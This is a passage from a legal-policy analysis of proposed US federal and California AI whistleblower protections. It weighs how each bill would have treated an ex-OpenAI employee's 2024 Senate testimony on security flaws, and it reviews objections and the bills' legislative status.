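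1. A violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
2. A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
3. An "AI security vulnerability", which is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means".

The third subject fits the security statement closely. Saunders would not have had to show that OpenAI's flaws were illegal, that anyone had used them, or that a theft would have led to deaths. The bill also has no computing threshold. It compares the technology with the state of the art at the time of the lapse, a standard GPT-4 easily met when it was new.

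LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the protection for reporting dangers the bill's most important feature, because California's general statute covers only reports of suspected violations of law. The employee must reasonably believe that what she reports falls under one of the three headings. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but reasonable belief is a little stricter, because the bill would not protect an employee whose belief was sincere but unreasonable.

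#### Who may report, and to whom

The bill covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones, so it avoids the dispute over whether "employee" includes someone who has left. It would protect Saunders seven months after he resigned. Toner would probably still have to rely on the privilege for legislative witnesses, because a nonprofit director is not normally an employee or a contractor, and the bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work.

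A report may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a supervisor, or someone else in the company with authority to deal with the problem. It may also go to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". A separate clause covers testimony in "any investigation of Congress". The September 2024 hearing was meant more to inform legislation than to investigate OpenAI, so Saunders would have done better to rely on the committee wording, which isn't limited to investigations.

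Grassley's bill would very probably protect testimony at an open hearing. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only when the disclosure is confidential, but the bill has no similar condition. A company could argue that it had punished the witness for informing the public, not the committee. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which would be difficult because the committee and the public heard the same testimony at the same time.

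This protection would not cover the witness if he repeated the statement to a reporter. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill does not address disclosures to the press or the public. They propose protecting such disclosures when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They acknowledge that American law has no precedent for letting employees go straight to the public, although some other countries allow it.

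#### What a whistleblower could recover

The bill forbids employers from dismissing, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a whistleblower, or discriminating against one in the terms of "employment or post-employment". Under such a rule, Saunders could have argued that access to OpenAI's tender offers was one of his post-employment terms. In 2024, no statute clearly supported that argument.

An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees.

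Grassley's bill allows several years for a lawsuit, but an employee can sue only after complaining to the department. For that step, the bill uses the complaint procedure in an aviation safety law, which gives a complainant 90 days to file. The bill sets no other deadline for the complaint, so an employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer might already be too late.

The remedies also suit ordinary employees better than AI researchers, who receive much of their pay as equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Suppose an engineer who earns that much, half of it in equity, is dismissed and out of work for a year. If "back pay" includes equity, doubling it gives her about $1.1 million. If it covers only salary, she gets about $557,000, the same as she would have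 earned in her job.

Courts have not settled which reading is right. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages. The ruling also weakens Lessig's argument that OpenAI could not lawfully take vested equity from people who left. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

Saunders had resigned, so he would have had no lost pay to double. If he had been shut out of a tender offer, he would still have owned his units, so his loss would have depended on their later value.

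#### Contracts and arbitration

Under the bill, no contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no agreement could require an employee to go through arbitration before seeking relief. The release of claims and the arbitration clause in OpenAI's exit agreement would not have stopped Saunders from suing over retaliation for the security statement.

OpenAI could have argued that the bill protects only "lawful" acts and that breaking a confidentiality agreement is not lawful. That argument is weak, because accepting it would let a company do by contract what the ban on waivers forbids. Still, the bill does not stop a company from starting its own arbitration, as Meta did against Wynn-Williams. The whistleblower might then have to raise the law as a defence to an arbitrator before a judge saw the case.

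### The defence bill amendment

Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee in 2025, but the Senate treated his bill as employment law and referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so he could not schedule a committee vote on it. The bill was still in that committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

That month Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment, numbered 6115, to the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so senators often attach proposals that would be unlikely to get a vote on their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved its version and released the text on 16 June, according to Siegel (2026) in *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*. To add the amendment, the sponsors therefore needed a vote of the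 full Senate or the agreement of the negotiators who would write the final text.

Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered them.

Filing an amendment commits the Senate to very little. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists many amendments to the same bill, each of which the Senate ordered "to lie on the table". Here the phrase means that a senator may call the amendment up later, though most are never called up.

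There is no clear public sign that the Senate voted on amendment 6115, the whistleblower amendment, or that the negotiators accepted it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups were still asking Congress on 2 November to add a cybersecurity measure to the defence bill, so the text was probably still open.

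### The Great American AI Act draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the lead House sponsor of Grassley's bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress considers AI whistleblower law*. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, who had written to Altman with Warren two years earlier, released a 269-page discussion draft that included a weaker version of the bill.

Section 113 of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) repeats much of Grassley's bill almost word for word. It has the same recipients, remedies and bar on waivers, and it also covers former staff. But its definition of an "AI violation" includes only violations of federal law. It omits both the danger standard and the security vulnerability. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* describes the section as protecting reports of violations of federal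 law.

Section 113 may have kept the danger standard through a cross-reference. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A judge could conclude that Congress meant to give AI workers the same protection, or that those paragraphs concern government staff and so a private engineer's report cannot be a disclosure under them. An employee deciding whether to speak to a senator could not be sure which reading a court would adopt.

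Without the cross-reference, Saunders too would have needed a federal law that OpenAI's poor security had broken. The draft would have created one for the future by requiring large developers to publish how they protect model weights and fining them up to $1 million a day for breaches. It applied only to models above SB 53's computing threshold, so it would probably not have covered GPT-4.

For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft exempted generally applicable laws, so California's general whistleblower statute would have survived, but SB 53's protection for warnings about danger might not have.

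This was much narrower than an earlier attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that moratorium from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The Frontier Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the Frontier Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers but left out the draft's whistleblower section.

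The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd because the bill also creates a confidential channel through which any "member of the public" may report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This channel is close to the point of contact Saunders asked for. An employee could use it to warn the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for doing so.

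The post also lists SB 53 among the state laws that the sponsors expect the bill to displace. If a court agreed, and held that this included SB 53's employment provisions, AI workers in California could lose their protection for warning about danger without gaining any federal protection. In 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo had treated federal preemption as a minor concern, noting that Congress could override SB 1047 if it ever acted, but they had not considered a federal law without whistleblower protections.

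U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would still help some insiders indirectly, by requiring large developers to write and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights. Failing to follow it would break federal law, and a Californian who reported the failure could use section 1102.5, provided that the Act did not preempt the state's general employment law. Saunders could have done so only if the model was above the computing threshold and "employee" included former employees.

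Of the witnesses' requests, the bill most closely follows Toner's proposal for licensed auditors. It would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other. Licensed organisations would separately assess the biggest developers.

Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems after the attack on Hugging Face. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

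### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

The witnesses had also supported Blumenthal and Hawley's framework for an AI law. The two senators turned part of it into S.2938, which they introduced in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part. This compulsory testing replaces the framework's licences. Hawley and Durbin, who had also questioned the witnesses, put another part of the framework, liability for harm, into a separate bill.

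S.2938 covers AI systems, not how companies treat their staff, so it would not have protected Saunders. But it would give government testers a legal right to examine models, so Congress could get evidence without relying on someone to resign first. The testers would still miss much of what an insider sees, such as a manager dismissing a warning because of a launch date.

Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote in a September 2026 letter, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The vote does not appear to have taken place.

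### Objections to the bills

AI companies have argued that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets. Saunders and Kokotajlo responded in 2024 that SB 1047 protected only disclosures to government officials. Grassley's bill similarly protects only disclosures to the government and to people inside the company. This limit helps protect trade secrets when an insider writes privately to a regulator, but it does little in an open hearing, which competitors can watch. Congress could keep the protection and reduce the risk by hearing sensitive details in private. Mitchell had offered to share her methods for searching datasets this way.

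Employers have a different reason to worry about Grassley's bill, which applies to almost any business and covers the use of AI as well as its development. A clerk who reported that her hospital's AI billing software was overcharging the government could claim double back pay under a law that its sponsors promoted as protection for AI insiders. That may be a good result, but the bill's breadth gives every industry a reason to lobby against it. California avoided the problem by limiting SB 53 to frontier developers, and Congress could do the same without weakening the protection for people like Saunders.

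Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", because federal whistleblower law has no such requirement. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They are right that courts would need years to work out what "appropriately" means, but they overstate the burden on employees, who need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The words do not apply to security vulnerabilities, so they would not have affected Saunders.

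They also identify people whom the bill misses. A researcher at an outside evaluator such as METR may know as much about a model's failures as the developer's own staff, but she works for the evaluator. If OpenAI cut off METR's access because METR's president had testified to Hawley, the bill would probably offer no remedy. The bill also does not mention immigration status, although many AI researchers depend on a work visa that their employer sponsors and may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

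Mitchell raised the more basic objection that companies can easily disguise retaliation. Grassley's bill partly addresses this by making the company prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does in some cases. They would also add fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, which is up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A fine of that size is harder for a company to accept as a business expense than one engineer's back pay.

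House Speaker Mike Johnson objects to AI regulation on the grounds that Congress should "not smother American innovation". That objection hardly applies to a whistleblower law, which does not tell a company what to build or when to release it. Gitau and colleagues present protected disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because a government that hears about problems early has less need to write rules for every possible problem.

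Johnson's concern fits the audits and testing in the other bills better. Many supporters of those measures prefer one national standard to a different law in each state. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, accepted the idea of a national standard but told Roll Call that it "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Frontier Act preempts more whistleblower protection than it provides.

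### Where the measures stand

The table applies each measure to the security statement as if it had been in force in September 2024. None would protect Saunders retroactively. Federal bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

| Measure | Would it protect the security statement? | Would it cover an open Senate hearing? | Position in early December 2026 |
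|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Probably not; the link to critical harm was too weak | No | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Probably not; high threshold, and former staff may not qualify | Possibly, as a report to "a federal authority" | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, as a report of a security vulnerability | Very probably | No committee vote on record |
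| Defence bill amendment 6115 | Probably, since its protections are nearly identical | Very probably | Fate unclear |
| Great American AI Act draft | Only if the flaws broke federal law, or a court read the cross-reference generously | Yes, for a report it protects | A discussion draft; the sponsors introduced part of it as the Frontier Act |
| Frontier Act | No | No | Pending in a House committee |
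| S.2938 | No | No | Pending in the Senate |

Congress had passed very little AI legislation of any kind. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills, listed only one enacted law, on sexual images published without consent.

### How much the hearing contributed

The best evidence of the hearing's influence is that three of the seven senators who questioned the witnesses sponsored a whistleblower bill eight months later. The bill also protects people who report dangers, as Saunders and Toner had requested, and has a separate category for the kind of security failure Saunders described. That category has no obvious model in older whistleblower law.

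Other explanations fit most of the bill at least as well. Grassley, who did not question the witnesses, had taken up the subject well before the hearing. The Right to Warn letter had already argued that ordinary whistleblower laws do not cover risks that are still legal. The danger standard comes from the law for federal employees, and the remedies follow earlier whistleblower statutes. Even the security category could have come from the hack at OpenAI and Aschenbrenner's dismissal, both of which the press had covered before September 2024.

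The hearing probably made little difference in California. The legislature had passed SB 1047 before the witnesses spoke, Newsom vetoed it anyway, and SB 53 grew out of that dispute. The state laws that the Frontier Act would replace influenced it more than the hearing did, and the Act's supporters have used the attack on Hugging Face to argue that it is urgent.

The hearing may still have helped to recruit Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar as sponsors of the bill, since they heard the case for it there in person, but they could have sponsored it anyway. The line about technology that someone could acquire by theft is the most likely to have come from the witnesses, if any did. Grassley's staff could say whether it did, but they do not appear to have explained publicly where the wording came from.
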